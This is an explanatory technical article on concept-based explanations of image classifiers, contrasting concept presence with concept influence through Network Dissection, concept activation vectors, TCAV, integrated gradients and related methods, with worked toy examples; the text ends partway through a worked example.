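# Concept presence and concept influence in explanations of image classifiers

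## Whether a concept is there and whether it matters

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as zebra, taxi or melanoma. A common kind is the convolutional neural network, which performs a long series of arithmetic operations using millions of numbers learned from labelled pictures. No programmer wrote the rule that leads from picture to label, so nobody can look it up in the code, and researchers have built many tools for working out why a picture got its label. Concept-based explanations are given in terms of concepts, which are visual properties that a person can name, such as stripes, a wheel or a surgical marker on skin.

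An explanation of an image classifier can describe concept presence, which means that the network's activations register a concept in the picture, or concept influence, which means that the concept raises or lowers the classifier's output for some class. People easily confuse the two, but they should be kept separate because a network can register the grass behind a zebra without the grass affecting the zebra score.

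### From pixels to a class score

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of a pixel. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018), an introduction for radiologists, describes how a small grid of learned numbers called a kernel, typically 3 × 3, slides across the picture. At each position the network multiplies every kernel entry by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. For example, a kernel whose three columns hold −1, 2 and −1 in every row responds to thin vertical lines. The sum is 6 over a patch with a bright middle column (1) and dark sides (0), and 0 over an evenly bright patch.

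A function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), then turns negative sums into zero. Each resulting number is an activation, and the grid of them is a feature map, which roughly keeps the layout of the picture. A layer has many kernels, and each produces one feature map, or channel. The next layer applies its own kernels to those maps, so deeper layers detect more complex patterns. Pooling layers between them shrink the maps. At the end, fully connected layers combine the remaining values into one raw score per class, called a logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

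Explanation methods often use a class's logit rather than its probability, because the probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. If a two-class classifier gives zebra a logit of 3.5 and horse a logit of 1.5, the zebra probability is about 0.88. Lowering the horse logit to 0.5 raises the zebra probability to about 0.95, though the evidence for a zebra has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this reason for using logits when they generated images to maximise a class's score.

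In one common design the last step is simple enough to write out. The network averages each final feature map over all positions and takes a weighted sum of the averages. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, write the class score, up to a constant, as

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

where $f_k(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(x,y)$ and $w_k^c$ is the weight from that channel to class $c$. They read $f_k$ as a map of the presence of some visual pattern, and $w_k^c$ as the importance of that pattern for the class. So presence and influence are already two separate factors in the formula. The catch is that the pattern has no name, and a channel need not match anything a person would call a concept. The tidy separation also holds only at the last layer. Further back, a good deal of nonlinear computation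 lies between an activation and the logit, and no single weight connects them.

A gradient gives, for each input, how fast the output changes when that input changes by a tiny amount. Training uses the gradient of an error measure with respect to the kernels and weights to determine how to adjust them. Explanation methods hold the trained network fixed and take the gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels or the activations of some layer.

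### Three questions about one concept

No part of a trained network is labelled "stripes", so a person has to supply the concept. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) define a concept as whatever a chosen set of example pictures has in common. The set for "curly" might include hairstyles and textures. In some of their tests, 30 pictures from an image search engine were enough. The concept doesn't have to be one of the classifier's classes, and the pictures don't have to come from its training data. One concept can also be part of another, as a wheel is part of a car, or two can cover the same pixels, as stripes and a coat do.

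Once the concept is fixed, a person can usually tell whether it is in the picture by looking. Finding out whether the network detects it requires examining the activations. Finding out whether it changes the output requires a way to relate the concept to the logit, which examining activations alone does not provide.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, distinguish sharply between whether a network registers a concept and whether it uses it. They treat a concept as something a network writes into its activations and can later read out. A detector that reads the concept out shows where it is in the image, but they stress that it doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the concept. To test this, they change the activations along the direction in which the concept is written and measure how the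 output responds. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, report the related finding that an image can strongly activate a single channel without that channel being useful for the prediction.

Other systems separate concept presence from influence by design. *SketchXplain* (2026) uses a concept bottleneck, a network that first predicts named concepts and then computes the class from them. The concept predictions indicate presence, and a separate set of weights gives each concept's importance for the class. *InterVLS* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) scores how far each concept is present in each image, then trains a simple linear model on those scores to imitate the classifier under study and uses the linear model's weights as measures of concept influence. This is useful when the classifier's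 internals are inaccessible. But a separate vision-language model finds the concepts, so the presence scores describe the image and don't show whether the classifier represents those concepts. The influence weights also come from the linear model rather than the classifier itself.

A concept can influence a classifier even when it is not in the picture, because its absence can keep a score higher than it would otherwise be. According to *What is Missing?* (2026), a channel can encode the absence of a concept, meaning that the concept's appearance lowers the channel's activation. In that study's ImageNet classifiers (ImageNet is a large public collection of labelled photographs), channels that respond to features of one class often also encode the absence of features of closely related classes.

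### A toy zebra classifier

A made-up classifier with three concepts shows the gap between presence and influence in numbers. Let $s$, $h$ and $g$ be the degrees, from 0 to 1, to which the network registers stripes, hooves and grass. Its zebra logit is

$$z = 6\cdot\min(s,\,0.5) + h + 0\cdot g$$

Because of the $\min$, increasing $s$ beyond 0.5 does not raise the logit. The grass term adds nothing to the logit and is included as a reminder that the network registers grass. For a photo of a zebra in a meadow with its hooves half hidden, $s = 1$, $h = 0.5$ and $g = 1$, so the logit is $3 + 0.5 + 0 = 3.5$.

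| Concept | Degree registered | Zebra logit with the concept at 0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 0.5 | −3 |
| Hooves | 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Grass | 1 | 3.5 | 0 |

In this photo of a zebra in a meadow, grass ties with stripes for the highest presence, ahead of hooves, but ranks last in influence. A perfect grass detector would correctly mark all the grass in the meadow without explaining why the classifier labels the photo a zebra.

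*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a skin-cancer classifier whose early layers registered a microscope artifact that its later layers filtered out.

The toy example also shows that a gradient can miss a concept's contribution. At $s = 0.3$, the gradient with respect to stripes is 6, so raising $s$ by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.06. In the photo, where $s = 1$, the gradient is 0 because stripes have passed their cap. The gradient for grass is also 0, even though stripes supply 3 of the 3.5 points and grass supplies none. Hooves have a gradient of 1.

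### What a saliency map leaves out

The most familiar explanation of an image classifier is the saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture that marks the pixels or regions that matter for a class. Simonyan and colleagues introduced the gradient version, starting from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight is that pixel's importance. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given picture, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. The map plots the size of the gradient at each pixel, taking the largest value across the colour channels. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network and requires no labels beyond those used in training.

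*CE-FAM* (2025) sorts later heatmap methods into those that pass class scores backwards to the pixels, those that add up weighted feature maps, and those that change the input and measure the effect on the output. According to the paper, all of them highlight regions but leave the user to interpret what those regions show.

The weighted-map kind shows why. Zhou and colleagues' class activation map is the sum inside their formula, taken one position at a time:

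$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

The map depends on the class, as it should. For a photo of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part. But each map sums over all channels, so it doesn't show how much each channel contributed. If a stripe channel contributes 4 and a coat-colour channel 0 at some position on a zebra's flank, and each contributes 2 at the same position in another photo, both maps show 4 there.

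De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visual-TCAV* that a heatmap centred on a golf ball doesn't show whether the network relied on the round shape, the dimples or something else. Achtibat and colleagues show three faces that a network has sorted into three age groups. The heatmap highlights the area around the eyes in all three. Their method, which splits the heatmap by channel, links the youngest group to large irises and round eyes and the oldest to heavy wrinkles. In a photo of a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap highlights the black eye and the red stripe on the head but doesn't show whether colour or shape was decisive.

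So a saliency map can't answer any of the three questions. It doesn't establish that the concept is in the picture, and a highlighted patch over a striped flank doesn't prove that the network detected stripes. It also doesn't give the concept's effect on the output, because it scores locations, and several concepts can share a location. In the toy photo, a plain gradient map would be misleading, since it would mark the hooves and leave the stripes dark.

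Saliency maps may not show people which of two concepts matters more to a model, even when the concepts sit in different parts of the picture. Kim and colleagues tested roughly this case. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions then roughly indicated whether it relied on the object or the text. Fifty people recruited online looked at pictures with their saliency maps and rated how important the image and the caption were to the model. Their ratings identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

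The test covered only two kinds of map and two of the caption settings, and some of the failure may be due to the readers. Still, people did barely better than chance, even though the object and the caption are about as easy to tell apart by position as two concepts could be. Kim and colleagues also cite work by Julius Adebayo and others, which found that untrained networks with random weights can produce maps similar to those of trained ones. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) still opens with the difficulty of linking pixel importance to meaningful concepts.

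### Detecting, scoring, removing

Three approaches focus on the concept itself. In one, an analyst detects the concept by finding a concept activation vector, which is a direction in a layer's activations that separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it. The analyst then plots a concept map of where the network registers the concept, regardless of which class the network predicts. In the toy photo, this gives 1 for grass.

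The analyst can also score the concept's contribution against a baseline, a reference input or activation that represents the concept's absence. Integrated gradients sums gradients along the path from the baseline to the actual input, which avoids the zero that a single gradient gives for stripes. De Santis and colleagues build on this method to compute one score for each concept and class. In one example, a network misclassified an ox as a dalmatian, and they estimated that the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit.

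The third approach is to remove the concept and observe the output, as in the table above. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early version, in which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus covered parts of a picture with a grey patch and recorded the probability of the correct class. However, a patch removes everything it covers, so one over a zebra's flank removes the stripes, the coat colour and part of the outline together.

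The choice between presence and influence matters most to an auditor checking a model for shortcuts, which are properties that correlate with the right answer in the training data but aren't what the model is supposed to judge. Rane and colleagues mention skin-cancer detectors that rely on skin markings or band-aids instead of the lesion. The auditor needs to test for both presence and influence. A model may detect a band-aid without using it in its prediction, and a presence test alone would wrongly count that as a shortcut. But without evidence of what the network detected, a large influence score may be due to some other property in the same place.

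## Detecting a concept and showing where it is

The simplest concept detector is a single channel. If its activations are high on dogs and low elsewhere, an analyst can use its feature map to locate dogs without training anything new. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a measurement.

### One channel at a time

The measurement needs pictures in which people have marked where each concept is. Bau and colleagues merged five collections into Broden, which has labels for 1,197 objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most labels mark the concept pixel by pixel, but texture and scene labels apply to a whole picture. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as cat, leg and black.

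They ran every picture through the network and set a threshold $T_k$ for each channel $k$, so that only 0.5% of the channel's activations, over all pictures and positions, lie above it:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

They then enlarged the feature map to the size of the human masks and kept the region above the threshold. This gives a mask $B_k$, which they compared with the mask $L$ that people had drawn for a concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that both masks cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers, with each area added up over the pictures $\mathbf{x}$:

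$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |B_k(\mathbf{x}) \cap L(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |B_k(\mathbf{x}) \cup L(\mathbf{x})|}$$

If a channel marks 100 pixels, people marked 300 pixels as dog, and 60 pixels are in both masks, the IoU is 60/340, or about 0.18. Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector when its IoU with some concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts exceed this threshold, the channel gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU.

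An IoU cut-off of 0.04 looks lenient, and even the good matches are partial. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show ResNet channels that match house at 0.142, dog at 0.216 and train at 0.293. These scores are low partly because the activation threshold limits a channel's mask to about 0.5% of the total area. If a concept fills 5% of that area, the IoU can't go much above 0.1, even if every marked pixel is right. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) is more critical, noting that only a small fraction of channels pass 0.04 for any concept, even in ResNet, the most interpretable of the networks.

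Human ratings give a better idea of how good the labels are. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 pictures per channel, with the regions of highest activation highlighted, and asked whether a label described most of them. The channels came from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise places. Only channels that people had already managed to describe were counted. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human-written ones. Broden's colours and textures could describe only a minority of the first-layer channels. In general, a channel that responds perfectly to something missing from Broden will score badly.

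Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual channels match concepts better than random mixtures of channels do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new channel was a mixture of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, and the later layers could undo it and compute the same answer. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, which shows that training had lined up concepts with single channels far more often than chance would.

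Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, found that learned combinations of channels detect concepts better, on average, than the best single channel. They note that a layer usually has far fewer channels than the network has concepts to represent, so at least some concepts must be spread over several channels. For each Broden concept, they learned one weight per channel and used the weighted sum of the thresholded feature maps to predict the concept's mask. For some colours, these combinations did up to four times as well as the best single channel. Performance peaked at about 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Many channels also helped to detect several different concepts. These results are compatible with the finding that a single channel detects concepts better than a random mixture of channels, because the weights here were learned.

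### Finding a direction from example pictures

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a mixture of this kind, learned without hand-drawn masks. The analyst needs one set of pictures with the concept and another without it, usually random pictures.

In the original version, Kim and colleagues pass both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer. They flatten each picture's activations into a list with one entry per position and channel, then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. This classifier is a linear probe, and its accuracy shows how well the concept can be read from the layer. Its boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the CAV is the vector perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the pictures with the concept.

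The other version needs no classifier. It takes the average activations of the concept pictures $P$ and subtracts the average activations of the pictures $N$ without the concept:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{\mathbf{x} \in P} f(\mathbf{x}) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{\mathbf{x} \in N} f(\mathbf{x})$$

where $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the list of activations for picture $\mathbf{x}$. De Santis and colleagues use this version and credit it to Martin (2019), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a Cambridge dissertation. By their account, Martin showed that it gives more consistent CAVs than two common linear classifiers, logistic regression and the support vector machine. A likely reason is that a layer with 512 channels on a 7 × 7 grid has 25,088 activations, while the analyst may have only 30 concept pictures. A great many flat surfaces then separate the two sets perfectly, and the classifier's choice among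 them can depend on small details of the data. An average leaves no such choice.

Suppose a layer has two channels, which average 3 and 1 on striped pictures and 1 and 2 on random ones. The difference-of-means CAV is then $(2, -1)$.

Either version picks up whatever distinguishes the two sets, so the comparison pictures matter as much as the examples. Kim and colleagues found that related concepts often give CAVs that point in similar directions. To draw a finer distinction, they trained the "striped" CAV against dotted and meshed textures instead of random pictures. They also warn that even randomly chosen pictures yield a CAV, so getting one proves nothing about the concept.

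One way to check a CAV is to sort pictures by how closely their activations align with it. With a CAV for "CEO", the three highest-ranked pictures of stripes were all pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs often wear suits and ties. But sorting ranks whole pictures, so it doesn't show which part matched.

### Turning the direction into a map

De Santis and colleagues' concept map shows where the match is. They first average the CAV over all positions, which leaves one number $p_k$ for each channel. With the difference-of-means version, $p_k$ is how much more strongly channel $k$ responds, on average, to the concept pictures than to the others. The averaging discards the concept's position in the example pictures, which is useful because stripes can be anywhere in them.

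To map a new picture, they multiply each of its feature maps by the corresponding $p_k$, add up the results at each position, and set negative sums to zero:

$$M(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k p_k f_k(x,y)\right)$$

Apart from the ReLU, this is the formula for Zhou and colleagues' class activation map, but the weights come from example pictures instead of the classifier's last layer. The concept map is therefore the same whichever class the network predicts, so it can't show whether the concept influenced the prediction.

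The last step rescales the map to run from 0 to 1. The obvious way is to stretch each map separately, so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. But then nearly every picture gets a bright spot, including pictures without the concept. De Santis and colleagues instead set the bounds once for each concept. They compute maps for all the concept pictures and summarise each map by its contraharmonic mean, the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values, which leans towards the high ones. The median of these summaries is the upper bound $u$. The same calculation on the pictures without the concept gives the lower bound $\ell$. They clip the map to these bounds and rescale it:

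$$\hat{M}(x,y) = \frac{\min(\max(M(x,y),\,\ell),\,u) - \ell}{u - \ell}$$

Here is the calculation for the two-channel CAV $(2, -1)$ on a photo of a zebra, with $\ell = 1$ and $u = 6$.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | After ReLU | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flank | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Legs | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Muzzle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Meadow | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

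A photo of a brown horse might have values of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 after the ReLU. Rescaling this map to its own range gives 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, as if the network had found stripes. Rescaling it with the concept's bounds instead makes all four values 0.

De Santis and colleagues measured the difference on pictures where they knew the right answer. They trained a small network on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, each tagged with a coloured square containing a letter (C for cucumber, T for taxi and Z for zebra). For each letter, they made maps for 200 test pictures with the tag and 200 without it, and averaged the results over the last three convolutional layers. They measured overlap with a version of IoU for graded maps.

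| Tag | Rescaling | Overlap with the tag, when present | Mean map value, when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Each picture separately | 0.400 | 0.441 |
| C | Bounds from examples | 0.425 | 0.003 |
| T | Each picture separately | 0.414 | 0.267 |
| T | Bounds from examples | 0.446 | 0.001 |

The choice of rescaling hardly matters on pictures with the tag, though separate rescaling is slightly better for C by another error measure. The benefit comes almost entirely on pictures without the tag, where separate rescaling leaves the map nearly half lit. Replacing the contraharmonic mean with a plain mean when computing the bounds cut the overlap for C to 0.246, while using the maximum raised it to 0.460 and made the map even darker when the tag was absent.

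### What a user can check with a map

A user can check whether a CAV picks out the intended concept by looking at its map. If the map for "striped" highlights the grass or the fence behind the zebra, something is wrong with the example pictures or the layer. De Santis and colleagues suggest using the map for this check instead of sorted pictures or synthetic images that maximise the CAV, though a map can also show a concept in the wrong place.

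The example pictures take little effort to collect. De Santis and colleagues started with 120 pictures of stripes and 75 of steeples. When they repeatedly reduced each set to 30 random pictures, the averaged CAV barely changed direction. They caution that two concepts in one network aren't enough to determine how many pictures an analyst needs.

Comparing layers shows roughly where in the network a concept becomes detectable. In the paper's examples, "car" is hard to detect in the earlier layers and clear in the later ones. Maps from earlier layers are finer because each activation there depends on a smaller patch of the image, so the layer where a concept is easiest to detect may not give the sharpest map of its location.

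A map can also show that the network doesn't detect something a person can plainly see. In the network trained without tags, the maps located the cucumbers, taxis and zebras but not the tags. When half the training pictures had tags, the maps located both. When all of them did, the maps located the C and T tags but located the objects poorly. They also missed the Z, with an overlap of zero on pictures where the purple square was in full view. De Santis and colleagues take this to mean that the network never reliably learned the Z. Its behaviour is consistent with that, since it labelled any picture without a C or a T as a zebra. But this behaviour shows only that the network didn't use the Z, and it could still have detected it.

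These results are the best evidence that concept maps describe the network and not just the picture. But the tags are easy to locate because each is a flat square in its own colour, while ordinary concepts such as "spotted" have no such clean edges.

### Tracing a concept score back through the network

*CE-FAM* gets its maps from text instead of example pictures. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, which can score how well any phrase fits a picture. The method averages each feature map in every layer of the classifier and feeds the averages into a small side network trained to reproduce CLIP's numerical summary of the picture. Comparing the side network's output with CLIP's summary of a phrase such as "blue feather" gives a concept score $S$.

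To find the region, the method follows the score backwards. It takes the gradient of $S$ with respect to the activations of a layer, averages it over positions to get one weight $\beta_k$ per channel, and forms the same kind of weighted sum as before:

$$R(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \beta_k f_k(x,y)\right)$$

The weights in De Santis and colleagues' map are fixed once the example pictures are chosen, while $\beta_k$ can change from picture to picture. The detector can therefore use different channels for the same concept in different pictures. However, the detector's map also depends on the side network, which may combine activations in ways the classifier never does.

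*CE-FAM* compares its regions with Broden's masks, using a score that is 0 for a random region and 1 for a perfect one. A region that scores above 0.5 is a hit. On a ResNet50 classifier, *CE-FAM* has a hit rate of 24.7%, compared with 19.9% and 11.4% for two methods that match each concept to single channels. This supports Fong and Vedaldi's case for combining channels. But for colours, *CE-FAM*'s hit rate is only 11.4%, compared with 27.0% for the better of the other two methods.

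Even these modest figures are generous, because the evaluation kept the best of up to four candidate regions from each method. With only the top candidate, *CE-FAM*'s hit rate falls to 14.9%. It does much better, at 74.4%, when the concepts are whole objects from ImageNet. Unlike the test on untagged pictures, the comparison also can't show whether a map stays dark when the concept is missing, because a region score needs a mask to compare with.

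The main drawback of working from text is that the results depend on the model that supplies the concepts. *CE-FAM* acknowledges that CLIP tends to follow the most prominent things in a picture and miss finer ones. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, a stronger model of the same kind, raised the hit rate from 24.7% to 29.5% without any change to the classifier. Some of the misses therefore came from CLIP, so a blank map is weak evidence that the classifier hasn't learned the concept.

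*CE-FAM* measures a concept's influence separately, by masking the channels most important to the concept one at a time and recording how far the class probability falls. In one example, a classifier mistook an indigo bunting, a blue songbird, for a goldfinch. "Yellow" counted strongly against the correct class, and covering the yellow regions corrected the prediction. According to *CE-FAM*, no ground truth exists for such contributions, so the paper evaluates them only on examples.

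### From location to influence

In *CAVLI* (2023), Shukla, Bharati and Turk infer a concept's influence from the map instead of measuring it separately. They reason that if the part of a picture that a network associates with a concept is also the part that matters for its decision, then the decision depends on the concept.

They divide the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and make many copies with random patches masked out. They record the classifier's output for each copy and fit a simple linear model that predicts the output from which patches are visible. The model's weight for a patch is that patch's importance for the class. This much is an existing method called LIME. Shukla and colleagues then fit another linear model to the same copies, but have it predict conceptual sensitivity, which is the gradient of the class output in the direction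 of the CAV. Its weights form the concept's heat map. The final score is

$$\mathrm{CDS} = \gamma \cdot S_{\text{CAV}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the correlation between the two sets of patch weights and $S_{\text{CAV}}$ is the conceptual sensitivity for the whole picture.

Shukla and colleagues' evidence is thin. They tested whether average CAVLI scores follow those of TCAV, Kim and colleagues' method, which reports the share of a class's pictures with positive conceptual sensitivity. For zebras, stripes have a higher TCAV score than grassland in all three networks they tried. In their table, however, grassland has a higher average CAVLI score than stripes in two of the networks, 0.26 to 0.17 in GoogleNet and 0.26 to 0.23 in ResNet, although they write that stripes came first in both. Even agreement would not have proved much, since both methods use the same CAVs and gradients.

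The deeper problem is that two concepts can occupy the same part of an image, as dimples and roundness do on a golf ball. Suppose a photo is divided into two patches of ball and two of grass, with class weights of 3, 3, 0 and 0. If the weights for dimples are 1, 1, 0 and 0, their correlation with the class weights is 1. The correlation for roundness is also 1 if its weights are the same as those for dimples, or half as large, because correlation ignores scale. $\gamma$ would be the same whether the classifier relied entirely on dimples or entirely on roundness. Smaller patches don't help, because every patch with dimples is also a piece of a round ball.

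The other factor, $S_{\text{CAV}}$, can tell the two apart if the classifier is sensitive to one and not the other, but then the gradient alone separates them and the overlap adds nothing. A gradient can also be wrong about influence, as it was for the stripes in the toy zebra photo, which CAVLI would give a score of 0. CAVLI's heat map is also built from the class output's gradient, so it would be blank for the grass in that photo, even though the network detects the whole meadow.

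Overlap also doesn't work when a concept's absence influences the classification. The network trained on tagged pictures classified a picture as a zebra because it had no C or T tag, and a missing tag has no region to compare.

De Santis and colleagues consider it normal for concepts to share locations, since several channels can respond to different patterns at the same position. Two concepts can therefore have nearly identical maps but contribute very different amounts to the class score, so the researchers' contribution score weights channels as well as positions.

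## Scoring a concept's contribution against a baseline

Kim and colleagues' TCAV score was an early way of turning a CAV into a measure of influence. It starts from conceptual sensitivity, the rate at which a class's logit changes when a layer's activations move a tiny step in the direction of the CAV:

$$S(\mathbf{x}) = \nabla z_c(f(\mathbf{x})) \cdot v$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, computed from the layer's activations $f(\mathbf{x})$, and $v$ is the CAV scaled to length 1. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures $X_c$ for which this rate is positive:

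$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{\mathbf{x} \in X_c : S(\mathbf{x}) > 0\}|}{|X_c|}$$

If the zebra logit rises along the "striped" CAV in 180 of 200 zebra photos, the score is 0.9.

The score depends only on the sign of the sensitivity. If the zebra logit rises at a rate of 5 along the "striped" CAV and 0.01 along the "grass" CAV in every photo, both concepts score 1. Kim and colleagues noted this and added that another measure could use the size of the sensitivity.

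Even random pictures yield a concept activation vector (CAV), so TCAV includes a significance test. The method trains the CAV many times, typically 500, against different batches of random pictures. It keeps the concept only if the TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5, which is roughly what a meaningless direction would give. In some layers of GoogleNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. However, a concept with a tiny influence would pass if that influence always had the same sign.

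TCAV is still useful for finding out whether a concept counts for or against a class. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. Aneurysms had a relatively high score for grade 1, although doctors associate them with a higher grade. This is consistent with the network often mistaking grade 1 for grade 2. But the score describes a whole class, so it can't explain why the network misgraded a particular eye.

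### Why one gradient isn't enough

The problem is worse for the toy zebra classifier, because its gradient for stripes is 0 once $s$ passes 0.5. If 90 of 100 zebra photos have $s$ above 0.5, the TCAV score is 0.1 for stripes and 1 for hooves, even though stripes add 3 points to the logit in those 90 photos and hooves can never add more than 1.

*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) defines saturation as the flattening of the output around the input. The standard example, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), is a one-input network that computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient method assigns zero attribution to $x$, even though $x$ is the only input that could have changed the output.

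Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), adds up the gradients along the whole path from a baseline to the input. For the toy photo, the baseline has all three concepts at 0, where the logit is also 0. IG raises the concepts together in a straight line, so at a fraction $\alpha$ of the path, $s = \alpha$, $h = 0.5\alpha$ and $g = \alpha$. The gradient for stripes is 6 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 3. Each concept's credit is its average gradient times its total change.

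| Concept | Change from baseline | Average gradient on the path | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Hooves | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Grass | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The credits add up to 3.5, the photo's zebra logit.

On real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to pixels, which gives a saliency map. De Santis and colleagues apply it to the feature maps of a chosen layer instead, because a CAV can relate channels to concepts. For channel $k$ at position $(x,y)$, the credit towards class $c$ is

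$$\mathrm{IG}_k(x,y) = \left(f_k(x,y) - f_k^0(x,y)\right)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_c\left(f^0 + \alpha(f - f^0)\right)}{\partial f_k(x,y)}\,d\alpha$$

where $f$ stands for the picture's feature maps and $f^0$ for the baseline, here a set of feature maps filled with zeros. The later layers of the network run as usual on each set of activations along the path.

The credits have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the change in the logit:

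$$\sum_{k,x,y} \mathrm{IG}_k(x,y) = z_c(f) - z_c(f^0)$$

This holds for any layer, apart from a small error from replacing the integral with a finite number of steps. When De Santis and colleagues used 20 steps instead of their usual 300, their concept scores changed by less than 0.002 on average, and the running time for one concept and class in ResNet50V2 fell from about six and a half minutes to a little over two.

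In Zhou and colleagues' design, the logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, so the gradient is constant along the path and the path doesn't affect the result. IG with a zero baseline then gives $w_k^c f_k(x,y)$, one channel's term in the class activation map. IG's extra computation is useful in earlier layers, where activations pass through ReLUs and pooling before reaching the logit, so the gradient can change along the path.

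### Adding up correctly doesn't settle who gets the credit

Completeness fixes the sum of the concept scores but not how that sum is divided among the concepts. In the toy photo, IG gives each concept a score equal to the drop in the logit when that concept is set to 0. This match depends on each concept having its own term in the formula.

A different classifier, whose logit is $\min(s, h)$, needs both stripes and hooves. With $s = 1$ and $h = 0.5$, the logit is 0.5. Because $h$ is smaller than $s$ all along the straight path, IG attributes the whole 0.5 to hooves and nothing to stripes, even though removing either concept takes the logit to 0.

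Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar example and compare IG with the Shapley-Shubik method from economics. That method switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each input's effect over every possible order. Here it would give each concept 0.25. Sundararajan and colleagues write that preferring one answer over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path partly on grounds of symmetry. If swapping two inputs never changes the output, and the two have equal values in both the picture and the baseline, they should get equal credit. They claimed that the straight path is the only single path that guarantees this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness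 claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use different sets of axioms to single out IG. One of these axioms, dummy, gives zero credit to any input that the function doesn't depend on, such as grass in the toy classifier.

IG's axioms are reasonable, but an IG score measures a concept's contribution along a particular path, which can differ from the effect of removing the concept.

### From channels to a concept

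IG in feature-map space gives one number per channel and position. De Santis and colleagues' method, Visual-TCAV, turns these into a single concept attribution in several steps. Suppose a layer has three channels and two positions, A and B, with these IG values:

| Channel | IG at A | IG at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 |

By completeness, the class's logit is 6 points higher than at the baseline.

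The method first sets the negative values to zero to keep only evidence for the class. The remaining values add up to 8, which is more than the logit's rise of 6, so the method scales them down. Their new total is the class's rise divided by the largest rise of any class. If the largest rise is another class's 7.5, the new total is 6/7.5 = 0.8, so the 5 becomes 0.5 and each 1 becomes 0.1.

Next come the channel weights. They take the position-averaged CAV, set its negative entries to zero and divide by the largest entry. An averaged CAV of (5, 1, −3) gives weights of 1, 0.2 and 0. Finally they use the concept map as a mask, multiplying the weighted credit at each position by the map's value there, and add up the results:

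$$a = \sum_{x,y} \hat{M}(x,y) \sum_k \hat{p}_k\, \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_k(x,y)$$

where the hats on $p_k$ and $\mathrm{IG}_k$ mark the rescaled versions. Suppose the concept map is 1 at A and 0 at B.

| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, scaled IG × 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Channel 2, scaled IG × 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sum over channels | 0.52 | 0.12 |
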